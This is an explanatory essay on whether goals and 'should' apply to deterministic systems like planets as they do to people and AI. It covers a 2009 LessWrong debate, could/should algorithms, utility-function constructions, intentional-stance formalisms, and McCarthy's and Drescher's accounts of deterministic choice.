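# Whether "should" and goals apply to deterministic physical systems as they do to people and AI

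## The planet objection and the terms it uses

We say that a person has goals and should do certain things, but we say this of a planet only as a figure of speech. Yet both are physical systems, and if the laws of nature determine everything that happens, they determine what the person does as fully as they determine the planet's orbit. If so, are we still justified in talking about the two differently? The question belongs to philosophy and to the theory of agents, where it bears on what an agent is and what it means to build one.

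### The exchange of August 2009

Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, discussed a sharp version of this question in August 2009. Anna Salamon had been working with Steve Rayhawk on Newcomb's problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the forum, had suggested to them. In this problem, a reliable predictor forecasts whether someone will take one box or two, and fills the boxes accordingly before she chooses. Salamon thought that people who disagree about what the chooser should do ultimately disagree about what would happen if she did things she will not do. She planned a series of posts that would reduce "should" to something more basic. The forum's index to the series, *Decision Theory*, lists four posts.

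In her outline, she framed the question as a design problem. Suppose you are building a machine to go out into the world and earn something for you. Why build one that uses the concepts "could" and "should" rather than one that simply acts in some useful way? Salamon noted in a follow-up that rivers, thermostats and evolution all change the world without containing an explicit model of what they could do. So the usefulness of such a model needs explaining.

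Silas Barta, a regular commenter, could not see the contrast on which the project rested. He wrote that he could describe any object as embodying "could" and "should" without making the description much more complicated. A planet embodies that it "should" change its velocity and position according to the laws of motion and gravitation, and it embodies where it "could" go if other bodies had different positions and masses. If everything is built this way, what would it mean for something not to be? Barta added that Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, had already made much the same point. Barta suspected that the project relied on an unstated condition that people meet and planets don't, and he wanted someone to state it.

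### Determinism, policies and the could/should algorithm

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. The usual picture of it comes from Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can therefore, in a deterministic universe, predict the whole of history. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Jenann Ismael challenges this image with a counterpredictive device, a machine designed to do the opposite of any prediction revealed to it. Such a machine is physically possible. One example is a lamp with a circuit that switches it off when the prediction is "on" and on when the prediction is "off".

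The device helps to distinguish determinism from the ability to tell a system its future and still be right. Determinism concerns what the past fixes, and it doesn't guarantee that ability. Telling Mars where it will be tonight won't change where it goes, but telling a contrary teenager which film she will pick may change her choice. So planets and people can respond quite differently to information even if both are deterministic. This difference doesn't establish that responding to predictions is the missing condition, though, because the lamp also responds to them and few people would say that it has reasons.

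A system's policy is the complete rule for what it outputs after any history of inputs. For example, the policy of a program that picks routes for a delivery van covers every traffic report the program could receive, including those it never will. We can also write down a policy for Mars if we count the pull of other bodies as input and the change in the planet's motion as output.

There are also two ways to describe the route program. A description of its mechanism lists the instructions that the processor executes. A goal-directed description presents the program as pursuing an outcome, in this case getting parcels to their destinations as early as it can. These descriptions can both be true. In these terms, Barta's challenge is to explain why a goal-directed description fits the program or its owner but not Mars.

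Salamon's own candidate for what is special about agents was the could/should algorithm, or CSA. (She also wrote it out in full as the "could/would/should" algorithm.) To specify one, a designer supplies

- a list of alternatives, *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, which the algorithm treats as the actions it "could" take;
- for each alternative *a*ᵢ an expected payoff *U*(*a*ᵢ), which stands for what "would" happen if the algorithm took it.

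The algorithm searches through the payoffs and then triggers the action for which *U*(*a*ᵢ) is highest. For the algorithm, "should" refers to that last step. For example, if a van can take the bridge in 40 minutes, the tunnel in 30 or the ring road in 55, and each minute subtracts one point, the payoffs are −40, −30 and −55, so the program sends the van through the tunnel.

This is compatible with determinism. Given that traffic report, the program was always going to choose the tunnel. The bridge and the ring road were still alternatives, because an alternative here means an action that a system considers or is said to be able to take, whether or not it takes it. Salamon rejected what she called the naïve realist explanation of why CSAs do well, which holds that the agent stands at a special point in nature where several futures are really open and picks the best one. She wrote that a CSA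 goes through one sequence of physical movements, and that we call some of them "examining alternatives" and others "taking an action".

It is unclear what the program is estimating when it assigns a payoff to the bridge, since the state of the world has already ruled out the van's going that way. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, a later post, starts from this difficulty. Yudkowsky (2008) had offered an answer in *Possibility and Could-ness* a year before Salamon's series, tracing "could" to the labels that a planning algorithm must put on actions in order to search through them. The definition itself raises another worry because, as Salamon conceded, one can build a CSA around any made-up list of actions and payoffs. The definition gives the form of an agent's reasoning but leaves open what would make the entries on the list the right ones.

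Barta challenged the definition on this point when Salamon published it. He asked whether it must be physically possible to read the alternatives and their payoffs out of the system. If this must be possible with present technology, people don't meet the definition, because nobody can do it with a brain. If it only has to be possible in principle, a pebble meets the definition. An observer can learn the laws of physics by studying the pebble, use them to compute what would happen in any case, and assign a payoff of zero to everything the pebble "could" do except follow those laws. Barta also doubted that people fit the definition very well, since they often act on a gut feeling and supply the reasons afterwards.

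Barta took the idea that the laws of physics can be found in a pebble from Yudkowsky, probably from the essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. The essay is about evidence and is fairly cautious. It notes that a pebble from a beach does not specify the Earth's continents or politics, because other planets would produce the same pebble. Even if a clever observer can infer something from a pebble, it does not follow that the pebble infers anything. In Barta's example, the observer draws up the list and assigns the payoffs. Barta would answer that this is also true of people whenever we explain their behaviour from outside, and that he still needs to hear what makes the difference.

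Salamon gave a partial reply in a footnote, which answered a reader of her draft who had wondered what other sorts of agent there could be. She wrote that beginners in mathematics expect to add fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators, and demand a reason when the teacher forbids it. People who think about AI, she argued, should likewise distrust any concept they cannot build from scratch. Barta thought this didn't help, and he had a point. The analogy gives a reason to want a sharp account of "could" and "should", but he was already asking for one.

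### Three uses of "should"

The word "should" has at least three uses, and the planet objection is persuasive partly because it shifts between them.

We use "should" predictively to say what we expect. Mars should be above the horizon by nine. Maria should be home by six, since her train left on time. If Mars is not there at nine, the astronomer looks for an error in her calculation or a cause she overlooked, rather than blaming the planet. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not where it should have been, they looked for another planet. This use undisputedly applies to planets, in the same sense as to people. It is also the most natural reading of Barta's example. Saying that a planet "should" alter its velocity according to the law of gravitation seems sensible if it means that we can expect the planet to do so. This reading does not imply that the planet has a goal,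 and the parties to the argument need not disagree about it.

The evaluative "should" is used to say what would be good. One participant in the 2009 thread said that a planet on a collision course with the Earth should turn the other way. Similarly, we might say that Maria's father should have lived to see her wedding. Neither sentence gives anyone instructions, and the second may be true even if no one could have done anything about it. Barta complained that his opponent was substituting his own "should" for the planet's. The complaint seems right, because we can evaluate a planet's path by our own standards, as we can the weather, without showing anything about planets. The remaining dispute is whether the planet has its own ranking of outcomes, by which a path could be better or worse, as a route can be better or worse by the standard of the person who has to drive it.

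In its directive use, "should" expresses what someone has reason to do, as in "You should see a doctor about that cough." The parallel claim about a planet would be that Mars should stay in its orbit because it has a reason to, and most people will hear this as a joke or a mistake. Unlike a predictive "should", a directive one can remain true when the person doesn't act on it. Suppose we know that Maria will not visit her sick uncle, though she has every reason to and nothing prevents her. She still should visit him, but it is no longer true that she should be at his bedside by now, if that means we can expect to find her there.

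Even someone who knows exactly how a system works can predict what it will do without knowing what it should do. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong in the same month as the planet exchange, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI that has its own source code, *S*, and a string, *X*, containing all its memories and sensory data. The AI has to choose an output string, *Y*, and Dai rules out "Run *S*" as an answer to how it should choose. An onlooker can find out what *Y* will be by running *S* on *X*, but the result doesn't show her which output would be right unless she already has grounds to think that *S* is a good program.

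The uses of decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, divide in a similar way. In her review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) notes that decision makers use the theory to guide their own actions, while theorists use it to assess decision makers and to predict and explain their decisions. The book is about whether one theory can do all three. These uses don't match the uses of "should" exactly, since calling a decision irrational is narrower than calling an outcome bad. But the division suggests that even if someone showed that the formalism of rational choice predicts an orbit perfectly, they would need a further argument to show that it can also guide or assess what the planet does.

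### The objection as an argument

Once we set aside the predictive use, Barta's objection concerns evaluation by the system's own standard, and direction. Barta made it in a series of comments rather than a worked-out proof, but we can put it as follows.

1. All physical systems are deterministic, planets and people included.
2. "Should" needs alternatives for the system and a ranking of those alternatives.
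3. Physical law supplies both for any object.
4. Therefore "should" applies to all objects or to none.

The conclusion contains the claim that if planets and people are both deterministic, "should" applies equally to both. We can call this the parity claim. Barta stated it in nearly these words.

Premise 1 is an assumption for the sake of argument, and Barta put it conditionally. Even if quantum mechanics makes it false, the objection is little affected, because chance events occur in planets as well as in brains and so give no obvious ground for treating the two differently. The premise mainly rules out the picture of an agent as separate from the physical world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, describes how our best theories of rational agency tend to be "dualistic": they put the agent outside its environment, with a few set channels between the two,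 as if it were made of different stuff. The planet objection never comes up in such a theory, because the theorist has decided what the agent is before she begins. Once the agent is one more physical system among others, someone has to say which systems are agents and why.

Under the second premise, "should" requires alternatives and a ranking of them. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a technical paper on decision theory, sets a similar requirement for defining a good decision: a process that takes the description of a problem and identifies the best available decision, relative to some set of preferences. "Best available" implies both alternatives and a ranking. But the premise is too weak for the argument, because the conclusion follows only if "should" requires nothing more. If it also requires a system that can get things wrong, or one that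 represents its alternatives to itself, then planets might have everything the premise mentions and still not qualify.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. As alternatives, Barta offered the places the planet could go if other bodies had different positions and masses. A CSA's list instead contains its own possible choices in fixed surroundings, such as the routes the route program could choose in the same traffic. We can easily match this by holding the rest of the solar system fixed and considering different velocities for the planet. For the ranking, we can put the lawful path at the top and everything else at zero, as in the pebble example, or use the principle of least action, which physicists sometimes describe as nature's preference for one path over its neighbours. Either way, the premise is ambiguous. It could mean only that physical law supplies alternatives and a ranking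 to anyone who knows the law and wants to describe the object, or it could mean that the law also supplies them to the object itself. If it means only the former, premise 2 has to mean that a describer's alternatives are enough.

The words "or to none" allow for someone who refuses to count any of this. She may say that the planet has no alternatives, because only one path is physically possible. Barta's answer used an example he credited to Yudkowsky, in which you could jump off a cliff if you wanted to, even though it is physically impossible that you will. Barta reasoned that physical impossibility rules out "could" either for both you and the planet or for neither. This is a good argument as far as impossibility goes. But the "could" in the example depends on a condition, "if you wanted to", and the matching condition for the planet is a different velocity or a different mass nearby.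 The parties disagree about whether wanting is just another physical condition of this sort or the very thing the planet lacks.

There are five main responses to the argument. People who think every deterministic system has a goal accept all three premises and conclude "all", so they apply "should" to planets too. Those who hold that agents are the systems that compute alternatives reject premise 3, because in the planet's case only the physicist computes anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others who make agency depend on which description predicts best can grant that anyone may describe a planet in this way, but they reject the step to "all or none" because the description improves predictions about people and not about planets. Those who think a goal requires error and correction consider premise 2 incomplete, because a ranking gives a system nothing to aim at if the system cannot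 fall short of it. Finally, those who think determinism leaves no "should" for anyone accept premises 1 and 2 but deny that physical law gives any object real alternatives, so they conclude "none".

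## The view that every deterministic system has a goal

The simplest answer to the planet objection is to accept that Mars has a goal, and that a pebble and a stopped clock do too, even if their goals seem ridiculous to us. One participant in the 2009 thread came close to this position, pointing out that people are made of meat and arguing that we should be suspicious of a theory in which people have preferences but trees and rocks don't. There is also a mathematical case for the view, and the mathematics is correct.

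### A utility function for any behaviour

Decision theorists represent what someone wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome and gives higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. If having a goal means maximising a utility function, we can find a goal for anything. Take the complete history that a system actually goes through, call it *h*₀, and define

- *U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*₀,
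- *U*(*h*) = 0 for every other history.

The system produces *h*₀, which scores 1, and no history scores more. So the system has maximised *U*, whatever sort of system it is.

But we learn little about a system from a single history. The route program sends the van through the tunnel this morning, and so would a faulty program that answers "tunnel" whatever the traffic. To fit a goal to the whole policy, we can score each step instead. Let *U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the policy outputs after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The two programs then get different utility functions, because their policies give different outputs when the tunnel floods. But if departing from its policy once would keep a system running longer, it could lose one point now and gain many later, so following the policy would no longer maximize the total score. We can fix this by giving a score of 0 to every step after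 the first departure.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed this construction in 2018, in a debate about whether very capable AI systems must pursue goals. According to coherence arguments, which were central to the debate, someone with inconsistent preferences will accept trades that are certain to leave her worse off. Suppose she would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, and a cherry for a banana. After three trades she has her original fruit and three pennies less. Some people concluded that a capable AI would avoid such losses, so it must maximise a utility function and therefore have goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, breaks his objection into two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function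 doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound but adds that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

Someone who thinks every deterministic system has a goal accepts Shah's first premise but rejects his second. They agree with Shah about the mathematics but disagree about what to call "goal-directed". Shah used the term in its ordinary sense, in which a robot that only twitches has no goal.

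Even the fruit trader can be described as maximising something. The research group AI Impacts points out in its essay *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate that history above all others. The trader, for example, may enjoy trading. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2021, imagined an airline that boasts of having pumped a passenger for money in the same way. The passenger pays to fly out and again to fly home, ending up where she began, but she doesn't mind because she wanted the trip.

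People plainly have goals that depend on more than how things stand at a given moment. A climber who wants to get up the north face by her own efforts won't accept a helicopter ride to the same summit, and someone who wants to keep a promise cares about what she said last week. An opponent may object to scoring whole histories, on the grounds that a proper goal concerns only how things stand at a given moment. Mars keeps leaving positions and coming back to them, so a ranking of positions can't represent its orbit as progress towards anything. But the restriction would also rule out the goals of the climber and the person keeping a promise.

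### Policies, imagined environments and success

The utility function above leaves out beliefs, which we normally attribute to people along with goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) includes both. The intentional stance is Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

In one thought experiment, a theorist studies a system only through its inputs and outputs. Time moves in discrete steps, and there are finitely many possible inputs and outputs. She knows the system's whole policy, which may involve chance.

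The theorist then invents an environment that receives the system's outputs and sends it inputs. At every step, the environment also emits a signal of success or no success, which the system doesn't receive. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy is more likely to bring about at least one success.

A theorist can invent an environment and define what counts as success in it. If the system's policy is optimal for that environment, she can consistently treat the system as an ideally rational agent that believes it is there and wants that success. The environment needn't resemble the system's real surroundings. It represents the beliefs and desires she attributes to the system, and the framework offers no easy way to separate the two.

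Suppose, for example, that a system can output L or R at each step and always outputs L. (To keep things simple, it receives the same input every time.) The theorist imagines an environment in which an L at step *t* brings success with probability 2⁻ᵗ, while an R never brings success. So an L has a chance of 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. To find the chance of at least one success, we multiply the chances of failure together and subtract the product from 1:

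1 − (1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …) ≈ 0.71.

If the system outputs R at the first step and L after that, its chance of failing at the first step rises from 1/2 to 1, and its overall chance of success falls to 1 − (3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …) ≈ 0.42. Other policies also do worse than always-L.

| Policy | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| L at every step | 0.71 |
| L, then R, then L for ever | 0.61 |
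| L, then R for ever | 0.50 |
| R, then L for ever | 0.42 |
| R at every step | 0 |

Every other deterministic policy contains an R, and changing that R to an L always raises the chance of success. In the formal version, the system and its environment emit their outputs at the same moment, so the signal for an output arrives one step late. This delay doesn't change the figures.

Always-L is the only optimal policy for this goal because the probabilities shrink. If every L had a 1/2 chance of success, always-L would be certain to succeed eventually, but so would a policy that output R a hundred times before settling on L, so both would be optimal.

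### Why determinism matters to the result

McGregor and his co-authors prove two results about which systems have interpretations of this kind. One is that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper with the proofs, describes a "doom environment" in which the system never succeeds, whatever it does. Every policy has zero chance of success there, so every policy is optimal. The theorist can therefore treat any system, random or not, as an agent with a goal it cannot achieve.

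She cannot use such an interpretation to predict what the system will do. She would learn more from an environment for which the system's policy is the only optimal one, because she could then work out the behaviour from the attributed goal and beliefs. Such an environment is said to specify the policy. The other result is that a policy is deterministic if and only if some environment specifies it.

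A system that randomises can't be the only optimum. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin to choose between L and R at the first step, and outputs L from then on. In the example above, its chance of success is the average of 0.71 and 0.42, or about 0.57. More generally, a system that randomises is equivalent to a lottery over other policies, so its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of those policies does at least as well as the randomising system. If L and R were equally good at the first step, the coin-tossing system would be optimal, but so would a system that simply output L at that step and one that simply output R.

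The remaining step is to show that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one in some environment. McGregor and colleagues do this by building an environment around the policy. It sends random inputs, each with some chance of arriving. At each step, the system succeeds with probability 3/4 if it has followed the policy exactly so far. Once it departs from the policy, it can never succeed again. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. A system that departs from the policy, even after just one rare sequence of inputs, has some chance of reaching that point without a success and then failing for ever.

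The goal in this proof is a trivial interpretation, in which the system aims only to do exactly what it does. The theorist also attributes to the system the belief that all is lost if it ever does anything else. We can give Mars such a goal by dividing time into steps and rounding its motion, and the pulls on it, to finitely many values. We can then use the proof to construct an imagined environment in which moving exactly as Mars does is the single best thing to do.

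In this framework, only deterministic behaviour can be the unique best way to pursue a goal, even though people often suspect that determinism leaves no room for goals. If Maria and Mars are both deterministic, the theorem applies to both.

McGregor and his co-authors describe an exception, adapted from a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. She is on a motorway with endless identical exits and wants to leave at the second, but she can't remember whether she has passed any, so she has to treat every exit alike. If she always drives on she never leaves, and if she always turns off she leaves at the first exit. If she drives on with probability *p* at each exit, her chance of leaving at the second is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at *p* = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the single best policy for a driver with no memory. So the match between determinism and unique goals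 can fail when we compare a system only with others that share its limitations. This exception adds some random systems to the systems with unique goals but doesn't remove any deterministic ones from the general result, so it gives no reason to deny goals to planets.

McGregor and colleagues show that an artificial interpretation of this kind can also stay coherent over time, with the attributed beliefs changing sensibly, as a rational agent's should when it learns. If a policy is optimal for an environment, then after any possible exchange of inputs and outputs the rest of the policy is optimal for the rest of the environment, supposing no success has occurred yet. In our example, after one L without success, the remaining chance is 0.42 and L for ever is still the best policy. The attributed beliefs change much as required by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in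 the light of evidence. We can suppose that no success has occurred, even though the system can't tell, because if it wants to succeed at least once, what it does next matters only if it hasn't succeeded already.

McGregor and his co-authors call their result about deterministic systems "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". We can't recognise agents by whether their behaviour is the best way to achieve something, because all deterministic behaviour is. The researchers ask what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent. They don't conclude that planets are agents, and they leave open whether a true agent has to meet further conditions. They suspect that trivial interpretations will rarely, if ever, be a fruitful way to explain real agents. Their framework doesn't yet include a way to judge which interpretations are better than others. Dennett would judge them by whether they help us to predict.

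### Too many goals

The obvious objection is that far too many goals fit. In the 2009 thread, a participant suggested to Barta that a planet might want to be a whale but be unable to become one, and we would still see it moving along its orbit. Barta first answered on physical grounds that the planet did not want this, which assumes that a physical quantity can serve as its preference. He later conceded that, in the sense in which people can want the impossible, he had no evidence that a planet doesn't want to be a whale. He could hardly avoid conceding this, because if success means becoming a whale and nothing Mars can do will bring that about, Mars is in the doom environment, where every policy is optimal.

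Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version of the point. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer what someone wants by watching what she does. They model a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases, but an observer sees only the policy. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever reward function it is given. For example, a planner that always outputs Mars's orbit will still output it when given a reward function for being a whale.

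Even without such a stubborn planner, we can't tell a goal from its opposite. Take the delivery van again, whose quickest route is the tunnel. A perfect planner that loses a point for every minute chooses the tunnel. So does a perfectly bad planner that *gains* a point for every minute, because it always picks the action with the lowest reward. We could describe the program as wanting a fast journey and being good at getting one, or as wanting a slow journey and being bad at getting one. In general, if a planner *p* with reward *R* gives a certain policy, the reversed planner −*p* with reward −*R* gives the same policy. More observation won't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy completely.

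Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help rule out a planner that is always wrong, even though such a planner seems contrived. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

Some trivial pairs are among the simplest. Any planner and reward together contain enough information to compute the policy, so describing them can't take much less than describing the policy. Pairing a planner that just follows the policy with a reward that is always zero takes hardly any more. The same is true of a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, which is our step-by-step utility function again. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases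 has to be longer. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language to make any answer short. But it suggests that a general preference for simple explanations won't identify the goals we think people have.

If we attribute beliefs as well as goals, even more interpretations fit the same behaviour. Someone who drinks from a glass may want water and believe the glass holds water, or want gin and believe it holds gin. The classical theory of utility starts from a person's preferences, which determine her utility function except for its zero point and unit, the same things that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. McGregor and his co-authors start from behaviour alone, and the environments that specify a single policy can differ in far more than scale.

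### Why the ambiguity also affects people

A defender of the parity claim can reply that this objection also applies to people, since Armstrong and Mindermann's results are about human beings. If a planet has no goal because too many goals fit its behaviour, then Maria has none either. This reply seems right, at least against a critic who relies on behaviour alone. Such a critic can't deny that the whale has a goal and still say what Maria wants.

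In practice, though, we favour some interpretations of people over others. If Maria plays chess badly, nobody supposes that she is trying to lose and is very good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree when they judge one another to be irrational, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and they think a program needs some of them built in to learn what people want. The defender will ask why we may make such assumptions about Maria but not about Mars.

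One participant in the 2009 thread suggested a partial answer. They suspected that we could start interpreting a rock's preferences in too many arbitrary ways, and that these attempts would never converge. With a person, different starting points might lead to much the same result because of how people are built. If so, Maria would have fairly definite preferences and a rock would not. But nobody in the thread described a way to test this suspicion.

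The parity claim faces a more serious difficulty with "should". If a trivial interpretation is all that "should" requires, then Mars should stay in its orbit, because its goal is to do exactly what it does. But Maria is not going to visit her sick uncle, so by the same reasoning her goal is to stay away, and she should stay away. This is not what we mean when we say that she should visit him. The defender treats planets and people alike only by replacing the directive "should" with the predictive one for both. To avoid this, he would need a nontrivial goal for Mars and a reason for choosing it other than that it fits Mars's behavior.

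The mathematics shows that every system can be described as goal-directed, and that for a deterministic system one such description specifies its behaviour completely. So fitting such a description can't distinguish agents from everything else. It doesn't follow that nothing does, unless fitting such a description is all there is to having a goal. In the same way, every whole number is the answer to some sum, whether or not anyone has worked it out. When Maria decides how to get home, she seems to work something out herself, and that is a natural place to look for the difference between agents and other systems.

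## The view that agents are the systems that compute alternatives

When Maria decides how to get home, she thinks of the train and the bus, guesses how long each will take, and picks the one that sounds better. Nothing like this happens on Mars. Several people who came to the question from artificial intelligence think this is the difference between agents and other physical systems. In their view, an agent is a system that itself generates alternatives, works out what would follow from each, and acts on the result, even if every step is deterministic. They therefore reject the premise that physical law supplies alternatives and a ranking for every object.

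### How a planner comes to treat actions as possible

Yudkowsky explains "could" using some of the earliest AI programs, which were simple planners. The programmer gives the planner a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions that turn one state into another. The planner searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

One way to do this is to search forward. The planner labels a state "reachable" once it has found a way to get there from the start. If an action leads from a reachable state to a new one, the planner labels the new state reachable too. Similarly, someone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, knows a way to drive from San Jose to Berkeley. Once the goal is labeled reachable, the planner has found a plan.

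The process needs a starting point, so the planner treats the actions themselves as reachable by default, or what Yudkowsky calls primitively reachable. Other things become reachable through these actions. For example, you can break the window because you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break it.

Suppose a warehouse robot is on a raised platform with a parcel to deliver to the gate. It can drive down the ramp, take the lift or drive off the edge. Its planner has a map with travel times and searches for the plan that gets the parcel there soonest.

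| Action | Where it leads | What can follow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the edge | The floor, with a broken robot, after 2 seconds | Nothing | The parcel never arrives |
| Take the lift | The corridor, after 60 seconds | A 30-second drive | The gate after 90 seconds |
| Drive down the ramp | The yard, after 40 seconds | A 20-second drive | The gate after 60 seconds |

The planner first labels all three actions "reachable", then works out where each leads and gives the floor, the corridor and the yard the same label. A broken robot can't drive, so the planner finds no way on from the floor and rejects the edge. It finds the gate from both the corridor and the yard, compares the lift's 90 seconds with the ramp's 60, rejects the lift and returns "ramp", as it always will with this map.

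The planner has to consider the edge and the lift as well as the ramp because it can't determine which one to output until it has finished the search. We could write a program that always returns "ramp", but then we would have to do the search ourselves, and the robot would drive into a barrier if somebody closed the ramp. The edge is the quickest way off the platform, and nothing marks it as a bad choice until the planner calculates that the robot would break. As Yudkowsky says, a search algorithm has to suppose that it has given each of several outputs, although it will give only one.

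Yudkowsky thinks that people have an instinctive planning algorithm and that "I could do that" is how its "reachable" label feels from the inside. Planning also involves ruling things out. In one of his examples, you have to cover one of three boards with dominoes, each with 24 squares. If you colour the squares alternately grey and yellow, every domino covers one of each colour, so you can rule out any board with more grey squares than yellow ones. Yudkowsky suggests that we have an internal label for states we have ruled out in this way, and that when people hear that the world is deterministic, they attach it to every action except one and feel that they have nothing left to decide. But determinism gives the robot no reason to rule out the lift before comparing it with the ramp.

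### Jumping off the cliff

The robot also shows how, in Barta's cliff example, someone could jump if she wanted to even though it is physically impossible that she will. The robot would go over the edge if its planner returned "edge", because its motors do whatever the planner returns. But the planner won't return "edge", because of how it compares plans. Now suppose a mechanic locks the wheels. The robot still won't go over the edge, but now it also couldn't, since the wheels wouldn't turn even if the planner returned "edge". So describing what the robot could do adds information to a prediction of what it will do.

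"I could jump off the cliff if I chose to" describes what would follow from my choice. It can be true even if it is physically impossible that I will jump, because my brain is built so that I will never choose to. Yudkowsky distinguishes this "could" from the one that expresses a small probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which doesn't mean that I could have one whenever I wanted to. If we confuse the two, we will think that someone who certainly won't jump is unable to.

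One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought the analysis achieved nothing. Someone who doesn't understand celestial mechanics might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning the mechanics, he could still insist that Mars could be anywhere *if it wanted to*, but this only means that Mars would be somewhere else if it were different.

This is close to Barta's objection, and we can indeed construct such conditionals for anything. But the robot's behaviour comes about differently from that of Mars. Its memory contains the number 60 for the ramp and 90 for the lift, and it goes down the ramp because 60 is smaller. If an engineer changes the 60 to 100, the robot takes the lift. We could change the path of Mars too, by changing its velocity or moving Jupiter, but neither its velocity nor Jupiter's position is an estimate of where some other path would lead. A sceptic may say that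 with enough ingenuity we could read such estimates into a rock, which raises the question of what counts as a computation.

### McCarthy's "I can, but I won't"

The computer scientist John McCarthy stated the view more formally in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002). He splits a decision into two parts. The first works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the second picks the action whose consequences the agent prefers.

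McCarthy's example is a man called greedy John, who can do *A*₁ or *A*₂. If he does *A*₁ he will have two million dollars, and if he does *A*₂ he will have one million. He prefers more money to less. So far the theory is non-deterministic, because it tells us what would follow from each action but not which action will happen. McCarthy then adds a rule:

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂) = *a*₁ if John prefers Result(*a*₁) to Result(*a*₂), and *a*₂ otherwise.

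With this rule, only one thing can happen, and John does *A*₁. A deterministic mechanism has used a non-deterministic theory as a tool for calculation. McCarthy thought that our sensation of free will comes from this process because we can observe the stage in ourselves when we have identified the options.

McCarthy (2000) gave a definition of "can" that applies to even the simplest deterministic machines. In a system of machines that send one another signals, each machine's next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one machine can do, we disconnect its outputs and send whatever signals we like in their place. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would bring it about, even if the machine itself never sends that sequence.

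McCarthy's example has three machines. Machine 2 starts in state 0 and adds each signal it receives to its state. Machine 1 sends it a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, while Machine 3 sends it only zeros. Machine 2 goes from 0 to 2, then to 3, and is never in state 1. But if Machine 1 had sent a 1 at the first step, Machine 2 would have gone to state 1. So Machine 1 *can* put Machine 2 in state 1 but won't. Machine 3 can't, because the 2 from Machine 1 takes the total past 1 whatever Machine 3 adds.

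What a machine can do in this sense depends on its position among the other machines, not on what happens inside it. It also depends on where we cut the machine off from the rest of the system. If we disconnect a man at his joints, we have to say he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we disconnect him where the nerves meet the muscles, he can't jump over it, but he can ride a unicycle. McCarthy didn't think there was a single best place to cut.

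A definition like this is useful because people can do many things they never consider. Maria could have taken a taxi home even if she never thought of it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this difficulty in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, pointing out that our internal algorithms might never list many of the possibilities open to us.

But McCarthy's definition seems to apply to Mars too. We can imagine disconnecting Mars from the rest of the solar system and varying the pull it exerts, and conclude that it "can" deflect a comet that it will not in fact deflect. So Barta is right about alternatives if having them only means that different outputs would have different effects. McCarthy distinguishes having choices from knowing about them, and says that knowing about them requires the right internal structure. The case against treating Mars as an agent has to be that it lacks this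 structure.

### Choice machines and situation-action machines

Gary Drescher, another computer scientist, draws a similar distinction in *Good and Real* (2006) between situation-action machinery and prediction-value machinery. A situation-action machine follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A". In the Reason interview *Pulling Our Own Strings*, Dennett compares such a machine to someone who carries a list of rules in her wallet. When an important decision comes up, she finds the matching rule and obeys it without knowing why. A choice machine, which uses prediction-value machinery, predicts the likely outcome of each action and chooses according to how much it values each outcome.

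Clark's review, also called *Good and Real*, quotes Drescher's answer to people who say that no choice takes place if the outcome is already fixed. Drescher says that by the same reasoning, a motor doesn't really exert force, because its motion was also fixed in advance. Choosing and spinning are both mechanical processes, and a process can take place even if its result is predetermined.

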